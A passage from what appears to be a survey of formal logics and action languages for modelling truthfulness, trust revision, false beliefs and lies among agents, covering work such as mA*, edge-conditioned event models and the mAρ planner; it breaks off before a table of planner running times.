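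The framework can also help detect tampering with machines. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, replaced alarming sensor readings with recordings of normal ones. In a simplified version, an attacker makes a motor's sensor report that the motor is not overheating. A nearby thermostat sounds an alert when the room is hot. When the alert sounds, the observer at first assumes the room is hot and has no reason to doubt the sensor. Then the observer learns it is winter, when the room is normally cold. The best explanation of the alert is now an overheating motor, so the verdict on the sensor's report becomes "false".

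Both papers give "true" as the verdict before the news about winter. This is correct for a trusting observer, but by the main definition the verdict should be "undecided", because no rule or default implies that the motor is cool.

Son and colleagues also compute which further observations would settle the verdict on a statement, which an investigator can use to decide what to check next. A "supporter" is a set of observations that would make the verdict "true", and a "denial" is a set that would make it "false". For the sensor's report, the smallest denial is the single observation that it is winter.

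The verdicts do not depend on who made the statement, and *An Answer Set Programming Framework for Reasoning About Truthfulness of Statements* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2016) explicitly makes them independent of trust in the speaker. The 2015 paper derives a reputation from them by comparing the numbers of true and false statements a speaker has made. It suggests that 70 per cent might be excellent for a salesman but not for a doctor. As written, though, the rule divides true statements by false ones instead of by all statements, so at a threshold of 99 per cent, someone with 99 true statements and 100 false ones would have an excellent reputation. A bad reputation has no effect on whether the observer believes the speaker's next statement.

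### Why trust and belief must change together

Yasser and Ismail, in *On the Joint Revision of Belief and Trust*, argue that neither can be revised properly without the other. Suppose c has told b that the coin is heads up and that it is raining, and b believes both. Then a, whom b trusts more, says "tails":

1. Agent b trusts a, so b gives up heads and believes tails.
2. Since c was the source of "heads", b now trusts c less.
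3. Agent b believed that it was raining only on c's word, so b may give up that belief too.
4. If another agent had also reported rain, b might now trust that agent less, and so on.

Step 3 conflicts with the usual principle that an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible. Rain is consistent with tails, so a standard theory of belief revision would keep the belief in rain. But it would be odd for b to keep relying on a source it no longer trusts. The argument does not show that b must always go through every round. Yasser and Ismail remark that only someone fanatical about information would continue indefinitely.

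To make such revisions possible, they give each agent a record of its beliefs and their strengths, its trust in each source on each topic, and who said what. They use these records to build a graph that links sources to their statements, and statements to the conclusions those statements help to prove. A new report may change a belief, or trust in a source, only if the graph connects that belief or source to the report or its negation.

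Yasser and Ismail then propose eight postulates for rational revision. For example, an agent's beliefs must be consistent afterwards, and hearing "heads" must never strengthen a belief in tails. A speaker may gain trust from a statement only if the listener accepts it and already has independent evidence for it. This last condition corrects a fault in Chow's credibility scores, under which every successful lie made the liar more credible.

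The postulates limit when trust may change but never require it to change. In a coin version of Yasser and Ismail's example, Jordan says that a coin is silver and that it is heads up. Nour, a more trusted source, then says that it is silver and tails up. Nour has confirmed one of Jordan's statements and contradicted the other, so trust in Jordan could reasonably go up, go down or stay the same. Yasser and Ismail conclude that general principles cannot settle such cases, and leave the choice to whoever designs a particular revision method.

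Hunter's *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* provides such a method. Each source has a whole-number rank, and the agent trusts sources with a rank of 0 or below. When the agent observes something, every earlier report consistent with the observation lowers its source's rank by a fixed amount s, and every inconsistent report raises its source's rank by a fixed amount w. The agent then revises its original beliefs with the reports of all the sources it now trusts, and finally with the observation.

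In Hunter's example, investigators at a crime scene believe there is no crowbar in the house and do not know whether anyone forced the door. They trust Juan but not Alma. Suppose Juan's rank is 0, Alma's is 1, and s and w are both 1. Alma reports that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar. Juan denies both. The investigators then find a crowbar in the living room. Alma's rank falls to 0 and Juan's rises to 1, so they now trust Alma and not Juan. They therefore accept her earlier report that someone forced the door, although the crowbar alone does not show this.

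Hunter proves that a method satisfies seven simple postulates exactly when it changes ranks by fixed amounts. The postulates do not restrict the two amounts, so a single error can outweigh a million correct reports, or the reverse. More seriously, a report earns trust merely by being consistent with the observation. If Alma had said only that the burglar wore a hat, finding the crowbar would have improved her rank just as much. A liar could therefore become trusted by making many statements that nobody can check. Yasser and Ismail's requirement of independent evidence would prevent this.

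Two related programs automate such calculations. The program in *Automated Logical Reasoning about Trust and Belief* (Hunter and Iglesias, 2024) computes how both belief and trust change after a series of reports. The program in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) instead records how strongly an agent trusts a source to tell each pair of states apart, and updates these strengths as the source's reports prove right or wrong. An agent can therefore lose trust in a doctor's opinion of jewels without losing trust in the doctor's diagnoses.

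### What a false statement reveals about the speaker

Suppose a looks into the box and tells b "heads", and b later opens the box and finds tails. Agent a may have lied or misread the coin, or a may have been right and somebody turned the coin over afterwards. If a lied, b has reason to doubt a on other subjects where a might gain by lying. If a misread the coin because of poor eyesight, b can still trust a about what a has heard. If somebody turned the coin over, b has no reason to trust a any less.

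Even if b knows that nobody has touched the coin, the error shows only that a was insincere or incompetent, not which. None of these systems fully separates the possible explanations:

- In Liu and Wang's logic, b concludes that a is a knave or a bluffer. None of the types in the table can make an honest mistake, because even a subjective knight says only what the speaker knows to be true. The handout mentions that types could depend on beliefs instead, which would allow honest mistakes.
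- Booth and Hunter point out that a doctor who is wrong about a jewel may be perfectly sincere. Their partitions represent the listener's view of a source's expertise, but they give no rule for changing a partition after an error.
- In the answer set programs, the verdict on an old statement depends on what the observer believes now. If John's family was poor when he said so but has since won the lottery, his statement becomes "false". The papers of 2015 and 2016 even describe John as a liar when the evidence turns against him, whereas the 2020 version says only that the observer cannot accept his statement.
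- Yasser and Ismail call a source reliable if it is both sincere and competent. They acknowledge that failures of sincerity and competence may deserve different reactions, but ignore the difference for simplicity.
- Hunter does not assume that a false report is a lie, but a liar and an honest bungler lose the same amount of trust.

Ismail and Attia's ranking of misleading acts would treat these cases differently, but the listener must first know what the speaker believed and intended.

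The framework of Balduccini and colleagues can help with the first of these. In another of their examples, Bob shoots a man who threatened him with a fake knife, and a court must decide whether Bob believed he was in danger. The defaults now describe how Bob forms his beliefs. He normally believes he is in danger when a man threatens him with a knife, unless he has noticed that the knife is fake. If a witness can establish when Bob noticed this, the court can work out what he believed when he fired.

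Agent b could reason about a in the same way. If b knows that a saw the coin clearly and that nobody has touched it since, b can infer that a believed the coin showed tails and therefore lied. If a only glimpsed the coin in poor light, b cannot tell whether the same false statement was a lie or a mistake.

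## Action languages for agents with false beliefs (2010 to 2024)

To judge whether agent a lied about the coin, agent b needs to know what a saw. Event models can represent who observes what, but the modeller has to specify every event, precondition and arrow by hand, and draw a new model whenever the observers change. An action language removes most of this work. The modeller writes short statements about what each action does and who observes it, and a fixed procedure generates the event model.

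Chitta Baral, Gregory Gelfond, Enrico Pontelli and Tran Cao Son developed such a language in stages. *Logic Programming for Finding Models in the Logics of Knowledge* (2010) describes the earliest version, mA, in which every statement about an action also names the agents who perform it and those who observe it. In *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015), Baral, Gelfond and colleagues put the observers into separate statements, which can depend on the situation. The language is now called mA*.

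### Statements about a coin in a box

Their main example also has a coin in a box, but the box is locked and nobody has looked inside yet. Three agents, a, b and c, are in the room, and only a has the key. The modeller writes statements such as these, where X and Y stand for any two agents:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| open(X) causes opened | if X opens the box, it is open afterwards |
| peek(X) determines tail | if X peeks, X learns whether the coin lies tails up |
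| shout_tail(X) announces tail | X tells the others that the coin lies tails up |
| executable open(X) if has_key(X), B_X has_key(X) | X can open the box only if X has the key and believes so |
| Y observes open(X) if looking(Y) | if Y is looking at the box, Y sees X open it |
| Y aware_of peek(X) if looking(Y) | if Y is looking at the box, Y sees X peek, but not what X sees |

An "observes" statement makes an agent a full observer, who notices the action and learns its result. An "aware_of" statement makes an agent a partial observer, who notices the action but doesn't learn its result. If agent b watches agent a peek at the coin, b learns that a now knows which way the coin lies, but b still doesn't know. An agent covered by neither statement is oblivious and doesn't notice the action. Actions that change the world, such as opening the box, have no partial observers.

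Since "looking" is a fact like any other, actions can change who will observe later actions. Suppose agent a wants to find out which way the coin lies and let b know that a has found out, without c knowing. Agent a can do this by distracting c, signalling b to look at the box, and then opening it and peeking inside. Afterwards c still believes that nobody knows which way the coin lies.

Agents cannot lie or make honest mistakes in this language, because an agent can shout "tails" only if the coin is tails up and the agent believes it. Listeners always believe what they hear.

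### Generating the event model for an announcement

Now suppose that the box is open, the coin lies tails up and a has looked. Agent a tells b, "It is tails." Agent c sees them talking but is too far away to hear, and a fourth agent, d, notices nothing. The modeller writes that the action announces tails, that a and b observe it, and that c is aware of it. The procedure then generates three events:

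| Event | Precondition | What a and b think is happening | What c thinks is happening | What d thinks is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails told (actual) | tails | tails told | tails told or heads told | nothing |
| Heads told | heads | heads told | tails told or heads told | nothing |
| Nothing | none | nothing | nothing | nothing |

After the product update, b's only arrow leads to a world where the coin lies tails up, so b believes tails. Agent c has arrows to one world where b has learnt tails and another where b has learnt heads. So c believes that b knows which side is up, but c does not know which side it is. Agent d's beliefs stay the same. Peeking produces the same three events, but the actual event depends on how the coin lies.

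The preconditions of the two "told" events also include the action's executability condition, which can reveal too much to an agent who only sees the conversation. If a could speak only when the coin lay tails up, "heads told" could never happen, and c would learn that the coin lay tails up just from seeing a conversation. Shouting has such a condition, but it does no harm because everybody hears a shout.

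### Looking at the coin with a false belief

Even without lies, agents acquire false beliefs by missing things that happen. Baral and colleagues knew that their language could not correct such beliefs, and said in 2015 that an agent would not be able to discover a mistake by looking. Son, Pham and Pontelli (2024), in *On Dealing with False Beliefs and Maintaining KD45n Property*, show what happens if the agent looks anyway. In a version with the coin tails up, b wrongly believes heads and looks into the box while a and c watch:

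1. Before b looks, b's only arrow from the actual world t leads to h.
2. The actual event is that b sees tails. Since b recognises this event, b's only arrow from it leads back to it.
3. A new arrow for b must combine the arrow from t to h with the arrow from "b sees tails" to itself, so it would have to end in the world (h, b sees tails).
4. That world does not exist, because b cannot see tails where the coin lies heads up. Agent b is left with no arrows.

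Son and colleagues call such an agent "ignorant", although formally b now believes every formula. This happens because product update can only combine existing arrows, and b never had an arrow from t to a world where the coin lies tails up.

This had to be solved before the language could include lies, since every successful lie produces a false belief that the victim may later check. The problem also affects knowledge, because an agent without arrows knows every truth if "b knows φ" is defined as "b believes φ, and φ is true". One can use this definition in KD45, so that a planning program needs only one set of arrows per agent.

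### Correcting the belief first

The 2022 version of mA* corrects false beliefs before the product update. If a full observer believes the opposite of what the action reveals, the procedure replaces all of that agent's arrows from the actual world with a single arrow from that world to itself. It does the same for partial observers who wrongly believe that the action's executability condition is false. In the example, b's arrow from t now leads to t instead of h, and b believes tails after looking.

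The correction gives b too many beliefs, because b now considers only the actual world possible and so believes every fact that is true there. Son and colleagues give an example that fits the story of the box. Agent a distracts c and opens the box in front of b, but nobody looks inside. Agent c still believes that the box is closed and does not know which way up the coin lies. Then a truthfully announces that the box is open. The correction leaves c with one arrow, from the actual world to itself. The coin lies tails up in that world, so c now believes that it lies tails up, although nobody has said anything about the coin.

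### Adding arrows during the update

Son and colleagues therefore changed product update itself. They keep the old way of combining arrows and add two rules:

- **Loop rule:** agent i gets an arrow from the new world (w, e) to itself if i recognises event e and nothing i believed at w fits it. More exactly, i has an arrow from e to itself, and no world that i considered possible at w satisfies the precondition of any event that i considers possible when e happens.
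- **Linking rule:** suppose (w, e) and (v, f) both have loops from the loop rule, and i considers f possible when e happens. Agent i then gets an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if a chain of i's old arrows, followed in either direction, connected w and v, but no single arrow did.

The loop rule is enough to make an agent b who looks at the coin and sees tails believe tails, because it gives b an arrow from (t, b sees tails) to itself. The rule also lets b keep a mistaken view of the world if b can find an event that fits it, whereas the earlier correction would have removed that view.

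The linking rule deals with the announcement that the box is open. Two worlds remain after it, one with the coin tails up and the other with it heads up. Agent c had no arrows to either, so the loop rule gives each world a loop. With only these loops, c would consider only the actual world possible and would "miraculously" know how the coin lies, as Son and colleagues put it. But before the announcement, c's arrows from both worlds led to the same two closed-box worlds. The two open-box worlds were therefore connected, so the linking rule adds arrows between them. Agent c now believes that the box is open and is still undecided about the coin.

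This does not work for every belief c might have had about the coin. The table shows what c believes after the announcement that the box is open, for three earlier beliefs. In the last two rows, c picked up the earlier belief from hearsay and would hold it whichever way the coin lay. The coin is actually tails up.

| Before | Ordinary product update | Correction first | Loop rule alone | Both rules |
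|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | everything | tails | tails | undecided |
| Tails | everything | tails | tails | undecided |
| Heads | everything | tails | tails | undecided |

The announcement was only about the box, so c's belief about the coin should not change. No method leaves it unchanged in all three cases. At a talk in May 2024, Son acknowledged the failure in the second row, where c gives up a true belief for no reason, and suggested that the linking rule needs to be applied more selectively. His slides present the removal of other false beliefs, which happens in the third row, as an advantage. But c has heard nothing that casts doubt on heads, so this too is something c could not have learned from the announcement.

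The rules do give the right answer if c has looked at the coin earlier. Agent c then believes tails in the world where the coin lies tails up and heads in the other, and no chain of arrows connects the two worlds, so c keeps the belief in tails. Agent c forgets the hearsay because the linking rule depends only on whether there is a chain, not on what c believes at the worlds along it.

Son and colleagues prove that their operator turns a KD45 model into another KD45 model if the event model satisfies KD45 and meets one further condition. The condition is that, for every agent and every event, either the agent recognises the event or the events the agent considers possible together cover every case. All the event models that mA* generates meet this condition. However, they consider only preconditions about plain facts, so the theorem does not cover van Ditmarsch's event models for lies, whose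 preconditions are about the speaker's beliefs.

In 2020, Buckingham, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed giving each agent two sets of arrows, one for knowledge, which is always true, and one for beliefs, which may be false. When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, a revision step points the belief arrows to new worlds. This resembles the plausibility models used for listeners who revise their beliefs.

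### False beliefs about who is watching

Deceivers often have false beliefs about their audience. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with a story in which Sally puts a marble into a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under four generally give the wrong answer when asked where Sally believes the marble is. Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, points out that the obvious event model for this story has Sally's failure to notice the move built into it, so the same model gives her a false belief even if she stays in the room.

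The original mA* avoids this flaw by recomputing who observes each action, but it does so only at the actual world and treats the answer as common belief. This fails when an agent is wrong about who is watching. Suppose the coin lies tails up and b leaves the room but secretly watches through the keyhole. Agent a, who thinks nobody is watching, turns the coin over. Both agents are full observers at the actual world, so both recognise the event in the generated event model. After the update, a believes that b believes heads, when a should believe that b still believes tails.

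In Bolander's edge-conditioned event models, an arrow between events applies only if its condition is true. The model for turning the coin has two events, "nothing" and "turn", which makes the coin lie heads up. Agent a always recognises "turn". Agent b's arrow from "turn" leads back to "turn" if b is watching and to "nothing" otherwise. Under the new rule for arrows, agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i has an arrow from w to v and the condition on i's arrow from e to f is true at w.

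In the keyhole story there are two worlds before the action, both with the coin tails up. Agent b is watching in the actual world, w, and not watching in the other, v. Agent a's arrows from both worlds lead to v, while b always knows whether it is watching. The update then works as follows:

1. At (w, turn), b is watching, so b's arrow leads back to (w, turn). Agent b rightly believes heads.
2. Agent a's arrow from (w, turn) leads to (v, turn), where the coin also lies heads up. Agent a believes heads too.
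3. At (v, turn), b is not watching, so b's arrow leads to (v, nothing), where the coin still lies tails up.
4. From 2 and 3, a believes that b believes tails.

Agent b also knows that a is wrong about this, and could exploit it by pretending to have been fooled.

Every edge-conditioned event model has an equivalent ordinary event model, but the equivalent can be exponentially larger. Bolander's model needs two events for a general action that changes a fact, whereas an ordinary event model needs 2^(n−1) + 1 for n agents, or 513 for ten. An ordinary event model made for this one story would be smaller, but it would need separate events for what a and b each think is happening. The modeller would have to include a's mistake about b in the description of turning a coin over.

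Son describes a later version of mA* that turns the conditions in "observes" and "aware_of" statements into conditions on arrows. In *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (2024), Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues solve the same problem with ordinary event models. Their procedure finds the observers at every world, not only the actual one, and creates a separate copy of the event for each combination of observers. This produces more events than Bolander's method, but the update is simpler because there are no arrow conditions to check.

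In another of their examples, someone phones agent a with a piece of news, and agent b has secretly tapped the phone. If the news is that a coin lies tails up, both agents learn this, but a believes that b does not know it, so it does not become common belief between them. Buckingham and colleagues leave open whether their method always preserves KD45.

None of this work covers lies. Bolander notes that many of the stories psychologists use involve untruthful announcements, which his framework cannot represent, and suggests using plausibility models to represent them. Buckingham and colleagues also consider only truthful announcements.

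### Principles for revising a Kripke model

Edge-conditioned event models are still used, for example in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (2025). Work on correcting false beliefs has turned to more general questions, such as how an agent gives up a belief. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) describes this by adding a second set of arrows to event models. An agent might give up a belief when, for example, Bob tells Alice that something might be true after all.

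Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, write that there is still no established theory of how to update a Kripke model when an agent discovers that one of its beliefs is false. They begin by asking what any rule for changing the model's arrows should achieve. To answer this, they adapt the AGM postulates for belief revision to a single Kripke model that represents the beliefs of several agents. The new information always has the form "agent i now believes φ", where φ is a plain fact.

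When φ is compatible with what agent i believes, the update copies the whole model, deletes i's arrows in the copy to worlds where φ is false, and adds a new actual world. Agent i's arrows from the new world lead into the copy, and the other agents' arrows lead into the original. So i learns φ without any change in what the others believe. If i had ruled out φ, this would leave i with no arrows from the new world, so i's beliefs need revising instead.

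Thielscher and Son prove that full-meet revision satisfies all their versions of the AGM postulates, and all but one of their postulates for repeated revision. But in the classical theory with one agent, if new information contradicts the agent's beliefs, full-meet revision keeps only what follows from the new information. An agent who learnt, contrary to its beliefs, that the box is open would forget everything it believed about the coin, true or false. The classical AGM postulates therefore do not rule out the defect that Son acknowledged in 2024. Thielscher and Son also develop a more sophisticated operator based on event models, and discuss why it is hard to satisfy all the postulates for repeated revision.

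## Trustful, mistrustful and stubborn listeners in an action language (2020 to 2021)

In mA*, nobody can announce a falsehood, and everyone who hears an announcement believes it. *Towards a complete characterization of epistemic reasoning* (Fabiano, 2020) added listeners who distrust the speaker. *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* (Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues, 2021) added speakers who lie. Both extensions belong to mAρ, a variant of mA* that has the same kinds of statement but stores beliefs differently.

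### Beliefs as nested possibilities

Fabiano, in *Planning while Believing to Know*, a doctoral thesis that sets out both extensions, represents a situation by a "possibility" instead of a Kripke model. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld introduced possibilities in the paper that also introduced arrow deletion. A possibility specifies which basic facts are true and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that the agent considers open. The original coin example needs two:

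| Possibility | Coin | a considers open | b considers open |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | tails | t | t, h |
| h | heads | h | t, h |

This looks like a Kripke model written as a table, except that t contains itself. Standard set theory forbids such circular sets, so the definition relies on an alternative by the logician Peter Aczel that allows them.

Kripke models with different numbers of worlds can make exactly the same formulas true. All such models correspond to a single possibility, so a planning program that uses possibilities does not have to store the superfluous worlds. It can also reuse old possibilities, because an agent who does not notice an action keeps the same set of possibilities as before. In one test with a coin in a box, Fabiano counted 1,461 worlds and 8,037 arrows after ten actions in mA*, compared with 59 worlds and 291 arrows in mAρ. *DELPHIC* (2023) later gave events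 a matching representation, called eventualities.

An ordinary announcement in mAρ has the same effect as in mA*. Full observers keep only the possibilities where the announced formula has the same truth value as in the actual one.

### Listeners who distrust the speaker

The 2020 version adds a trust function, which has the value 1 for a listener and a speaker if the listener trusts the speaker, and 0 otherwise. The values never change, and everybody knows them. There are two new kinds of announcement. Trusting listeners believe both kinds, but the effect on the other listeners differs:

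- **Un-trustworthy announcement:** listeners who do not trust the speaker keep their earlier beliefs about the content.
- **Mis-trustworthy announcement:** listeners who do not trust the speaker believe the opposite.

This is the distinction between distrust and mistrust, but here it depends on the action rather than the listener, so one listener cannot ignore an announcement while another believes the opposite.

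Fabiano also gives event models for the two announcements, so that they can be used in mA* as well. A normal announcement about the coin needs three events. Distrust needs five, because a listener who doubts the speaker must be able to consider that the speaker said something false:

| Event | Precondition | A trusting listener thinks it is | A distrusting listener thinks it is | A mistrusting listener thinks it is |
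|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails", true (actual) | tails | "tails", true | "tails", true or false | "tails", false |
| "Tails", false | heads | "tails", true | "tails", true or false | "tails", false |
| "Heads", true | heads | "heads", true | "heads", true or false | "heads", false |
| "Heads", false | tails | "heads", true | "heads", true or false | "heads", false |
| Nothing | none | nothing | nothing | nothing |

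When one of the first four events happens, partial observers consider all four possible, and oblivious agents think that nothing is happening. The written definitions in the thesis omit some of the arrows between different events, but the diagrams of the event models include them. Taken literally, the definitions would leave a mistrusting listener with no arrows after a true announcement, and so with contradictory beliefs.

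### Sharing a secret in Grapevine

The thesis illustrates both announcements with Grapevine, a standard test problem for planners in which agents move between rooms and share secrets. Agents A, B and C are in one room, D is in the room next door, and E is further away. Agent A has a secret, which is a statement that happens to be true. The others do not know whether it is true, but they know that A knows. Agents B and D trust A, while C and E do not. Agent A now announces the secret:

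| Agent | Role | After an un-trustworthy announcement | After a mis-trustworthy announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | full observer, trusts A | believes the secret | believes the secret |
| C | full observer, does not trust A | is still undecided | believes that the secret is false |
| D | partial observer, trusts A | is undecided, but believes that B has made up its mind and C has not | is undecided, but believes that B and C now disagree |
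| E | oblivious, does not trust A | thinks that nothing has happened | thinks that nothing has happened |

D's trust in A makes no difference, because D does not hear what A says.

Although C does not trust A, C believes that A is sincere. According to Fabiano, untrusting listeners believe that the speaker of a mis-trustworthy announcement systematically misperceives the facts. This does not fit the story well, because C starts out sure that A knows whether the secret is true. When A speaks, C gives up this belief and concludes that A is honest but unreliable. C would more naturally suspect a well-informed A of lying, but the language cannot represent that suspicion.

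### Why nobody can lie in the 2020 version

The update depends only on whether the speaker's statement is true, not on what the speaker claims. Suppose the coin is tails up and a says "heads". The formula "heads" is false at the actual possibility, so listeners who trust a keep the possibilities where it is also false. If b trusts a, b therefore comes to believe tails.

In effect, the action conveys to listeners whether the coin is heads up, whatever words the speaker chose. A trusting listener therefore never acquires a false belief about the content, while a mistrusting listener always does. The only form of deception left is telling the truth to somebody who will believe the opposite, as Augustine's ill-wisher does.

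The five-event model has the same limitation. The actual event is always one in which the speaker's statement is true, and a false statement occurs only in an event that a doubtful listener imagines. Making that event the actual one would not be enough to model a lie, because the model groups the speaker with the trusting listeners. If a has seen tails and says "heads", a's arrow leads to the event in which "heads" is true. This event cannot happen in the only world that a considers possible, so the lie would leave a considering no world possible.

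### Five attitudes

In the 2021 version, the content is whatever the speaker says. It counts as a lie if the speaker believes the opposite, and the speaker may also have no opinion. Attitudes, an idea adapted from Rodenhäuser, replace the trust function:

| Attitude | Type of observer | Belief about the content afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trustful | full | what the speaker said |
| Mistrustful | full | the opposite |
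| Stubborn | full | the same as before |
| Impassive | partial | the same as before |
| Doubtful | partial | undecided |

A stubborn listener hears the statement and ignores it, whereas an impassive one does not know what the speaker said. The doubtful attitude is the strangest because it removes even well-founded beliefs. For example, if a doubtful agent b looks into the box, sees tails, and then watches two people talk about the coin out of earshot, b no longer knows which side is up.

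The modeller specifies attitudes with statements such as "b has the attitude trustful with respect to a if φ", where φ is a condition on the current situation. A listener can therefore have different attitudes towards different speakers, and all five attitudes can occur among the listeners to one announcement. But the statement does not include a topic, so b cannot be trustful when a talks about the coin and stubborn when a talks about horse races.

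### How the update works

The actual facts stay as they were. What each agent considers possible changes as follows:

1. An oblivious agent keeps its old possibilities.
2. For a trustful listener, the update copies every possibility that the listener considered open and gives the announced fact the announced value in each copy. For a mistrustful listener, it gives the fact the opposite value.
3. For stubborn and impassive agents, the copies keep the old value of the fact. For a doubtful agent, there are two copies of each possibility, one with each value.
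4. For the speaker, the copies also keep the old value. A bluffer therefore does not come to believe its own bluff, as can happen in the systems of Steiner and of Lorini and colleagues.
5. The rules then apply again inside each copy, to what every agent considers open there. This updates beliefs about beliefs.

In step 5, trustful and stubborn listeners think that the speaker believes the statement, while mistrustful listeners think that the speaker is lying and believes the opposite.

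Step 2 edits the worlds that the listener considers possible, whereas the other updates for announcements select or rank them. If b is certain of tails and a trusted speaker says "heads", the update changes b's only possible world into one where the coin lies heads up, so b's beliefs stay consistent without a separate revision step. Editing also avoids the problem in later work by Son and colleagues, where agent c hears that the box is open and loses an unrelated belief about the coin. If c is trustful, the update changes only the fact about the box, so c keeps its belief about the coin, whether true or false.

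The disadvantage is that editing one fact can break its connection with others. Suppose agent b knows that a lamp is on if the coin lies heads up and off if it lies tails up. Agent b considers two possibilities, heads with the lamp on and tails with the lamp off. A trusted speaker then says "heads". Deleting arrows would leave only the first possibility, and b would correctly infer that the lamp is on. Editing keeps the first possibility but changes the second as if somebody had turned the coin over, giving heads with the lamp off, which b knew to be impossible. Agent b now believes that the coin lies heads up, but no longer knows how the coin and the lamp are connected and can't tell whether the lamp is on.

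### The rigged coin

The supplement to *Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* tests the rules on an example in which a coin is tails up in a box. Agent c put it there and stands in front of the box, with l and m on the left and r and s on the right. The coin is rigged so that it always looks heads up from the left. Everybody knows that c knows the coin's real position, and the other four agents are undecided about it.

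The agents can be wrong even when no one lies. If l and m look into the box while r and s watch, l and m believe that the coin shows heads, and r and s believe that l and m now know which side is up. The rules treat looking as a special kind of announcement, in which agents are always trustful towards their own senses.

In the main example, nobody has looked, and c lies by saying that the coin does not lie tails up:

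| Agent | Attitude or role | Belief about the coin | Belief about c |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | speaker | tails | c believes tails |
| l | trustful | heads | c believes heads |
| m | mistrustful | tails | c believes tails |
| r | doubtful | undecided | c knows how the coin lies |
| s | oblivious | undecided | c knows how the coin lies |

Agent l is wrong about both the coin and c, while agent m is right about both and realizes that c lied. Agents c, l and m also know how the others have reacted, so c knows that l believed the lie and m did not.

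But m has no evidence that c is lying. In another example from the supplement, c truthfully says "tails". Agent m then believes heads and wrongly thinks that c believes heads too. A mistrustful listener is therefore as easy to manipulate as a trustful one, since c can make m believe heads just by telling the truth. Since everybody knows that m is mistrustful, m ought to expect this, but none of the five attitudes describes a listener who does.

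The two versions differ on what an untrusting listener thinks of the speaker. In Demolombe's terms, the untrusting listeners of 2020 and the stubborn listeners of 2021 accept the speaker's sincerity but doubt the speaker's competence. When c truthfully says "tails" to a stubborn s, s stays undecided about the coin but believes that c believes tails. A mistrustful listener m in the 2021 version thinks that c is insincere but relies on c's competence, because m assumes that what c secretly believes is true.

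Each attitude thus comes with a fixed explanation of why the statement is not to be believed. None of them fits a listener who suspects that c is either lying or mistaken but cannot tell which, or a listener who thinks that c is bluffing. Fabiano remarks that one could easily adapt the scheme to other scenarios, but does not work out an alternative.

### Six properties of the update

Fabiano and colleagues state six properties of the update and give proofs in the supplement. If agent j announces a fact, then afterwards:

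1. It is common belief among full observers that trustful listeners commonly believe the content, and believe that j believes it.
2. It is common belief among full observers that mistrustful listeners commonly believe the opposite, and believe that j believes the opposite.
3. Stubborn listeners and j have the same view of the content as before.
4. It is common belief among partial observers that every full observer is certain whether the content is true.
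5. It is common belief among full and partial observers that doubtful agents are undecided.
6. If any agent believed something about the beliefs of an oblivious agent, it still does.

The fourth property is too strong. It holds for trustful and mistrustful listeners, and for stubborn ones who had already made up their minds, but not for undecided stubborn ones. By the third property, an undecided stubborn listener stays undecided. The rules apply this to the partial observers' view of that listener too, so the partial observers continue to think that the listener is undecided. In the paper's own example, when c truthfully says "tails" to an audience that includes a stubborn s, the doubtful r comes to believe that c, l and m know which side of the coin is up, but not that s does. The proof treats stubborn listeners like trustful ones at this point, but the definition of the update does not.

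### Public attitudes and single facts

The rules take every agent's attitude from the actual possibility and treat it as public. The original mA* treated observers the same way, which causes the same kind of error. Suppose b has found out that a cheats but pretends not to know. Agent a should then wrongly expect b to believe "heads", but in mAρ, a knows that b is mistrustful. A liar can therefore never misjudge an audience, although many lies fail this way. Only the speaker's attitude to its own statement is secret, so the listeners do not know whether the speaker is truthful, lying or bluffing.

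Fabiano explains that private trust is harder because the planner would have to keep a separate view of the problem for each agent that sees the trust relations differently. The 2021 version leaves private attitudes to future work because of the extra computation. Holliday's logic of testimony could already model private trust in principle, by letting b's reaction depend on whom b trusts at each world, but a planner would have to repeat such calculations for thousands of candidate plans.

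According to Fabiano, trust that changes over time is easier because it can depend on facts that actions change. Attitude statements can use such facts as conditions. For example, a modeller could write that l is mistrustful towards c if c has been exposed as a liar, and include an action that exposes c. But the language has no rule by which evidence changes trust. If l walks round to the front of the box after c's lie and sees tails, l corrects the belief about the coin, because agents trust their senses. Unless the modeller has provided for this case, however, l will believe c's next statement as readily as the last.

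Agents can announce only one basic fact, or its negation, at a time, because a mistrustful listener believes the opposite of what it hears, and that opposite must be definite. The opposite of "It is heads, and it is raining" can be true in three ways: heads and dry, tails and raining, or tails and dry. The update can only set facts to definite values, so it would have to choose one of the three or keep track of them all. Fabiano and colleagues decided against this because epistemic planning is already slow. The restriction also excludes every statement about beliefs, so Anne cannot tell Bill "I know your number", and no agent can vouch for another.

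### A planner that treats beliefs as facts

The rules are part of EFP (Epistemic Forward Planner), a program that starts from the initial situation and tries sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. Fabiano knew of only one other planner that could handle such problems, RP-MEP, which Christian Muise and colleagues published in 2015.

*Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* explains that RP-MEP ("restricted perspectival multi-agent epistemic planning") describes everything from one agent's viewpoint and limits how deeply beliefs can be nested. Within that limit, it treats every belief as a separate fact, so "b believes heads" is one fact and "a believes that b believes heads" is another. An ordinary planner, which has no built-in support for beliefs, can then search for the plan. *What you get is what you see* (2019) points out that, without possible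 worlds, RP-MEP can represent only single facts and beliefs about them, not arbitrary formulas.

The modeller also has more to do, because RP-MEP does not calculate how an action affects nested beliefs and the modeller must write these effects by hand. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, objects that modellers can easily forget or misdescribe some of them, and that the planner should work them out. But handwritten effects can describe any reaction to a statement, including ones that none of the five attitudes covers. A later option in EFP lets users define their own event models for this purpose.

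Fabiano compared the two planners on a version of Grapevine with four agents, 16 facts and 32 actions, in which misconceptions and lies can occur. The running times, in seconds, were:

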